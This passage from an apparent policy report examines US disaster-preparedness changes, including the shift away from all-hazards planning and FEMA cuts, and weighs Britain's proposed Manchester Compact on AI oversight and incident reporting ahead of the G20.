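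That last judgement is too cautious, because a hospital without electricity needs fuel whether an AI-assisted attack, a war or a storm caused the outage. Planners who start from failed services, as the law does, can prepare without knowing which AI system will fail or who will misuse it. RAND does advise governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove, and stored food and repair crews fit that advice.

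### What happened after the assessment

US policy then changed direction in March 2025, when a White House order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), told officials to move away from "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for the effects that many disasters have in common. The order also called for a resilience strategy within 90 days and a national register of risks within 240 days. The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026, about a year late. In it, the White House promises to strengthen the systems that keep the country running and to protect lives and economic growth.

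A risk register can help officials spend money on the most serious risks. But if each entry has its own plan, officials may overlook combinations of risks, the problem Portman and Peters wanted to solve. All-hazards planning is better suited to an unfamiliar disaster because nobody has to predict the cause.

FEMA was also losing capacity. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for the agency to be abolished in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). In a May 2026 briefing, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) described delayed grants, cuts to FEMA's response force and 118 days of shutdowns at FEMA's parent department. It told its audience to expect federal help "only for truly significant events". The National Homeland Security Consortium's *NHSC Agenda* (2026) records that state and local officials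 who met in June said they could not plan properly without predictable funding.

Leaving more to the states makes some sense for floods, which local officials understand best, but much less for an economic collapse. States' tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, and because nearly all US states have to balance their budgets, they could not borrow as the federal government can.

Exercises could show whether the plans work. Legis1 describes a national exercise that tests how well federal agencies coordinate, share information and speak to the public during a major cyber incident. The government does not publish the results of such exercises, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies have fixed the failures they found. Secrecy hides some weaknesses from attackers, but Congress could still require the government to publish the number of problems that remain.

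### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November 2026. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four protections:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
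- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham will lead a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

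Fast reporting would probably help most with the combined danger. If one country's developer found that criminals were using its model against banks, other countries could warn their own banks the same day. None of the four protections specifically covers unemployment, bank losses or military AI, so the Compact would do more to prevent misuse than to keep a slump from causing unrest or war.

US opposition to new bodies that oversee AI is a serious obstacle. Washington planned to press G20 members not to create them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. All 20 members then backed an approach favoring existing regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Britain could partly avoid this objection by relying on existing institutions, such as its own AI Security Institute, but governments that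 want as few rules as possible would still not welcome independent checks.

Britain faces China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The Greek headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A smaller group could agree sooner and start sharing incident reports. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and an agreement without those two governments would have little power over those developers.
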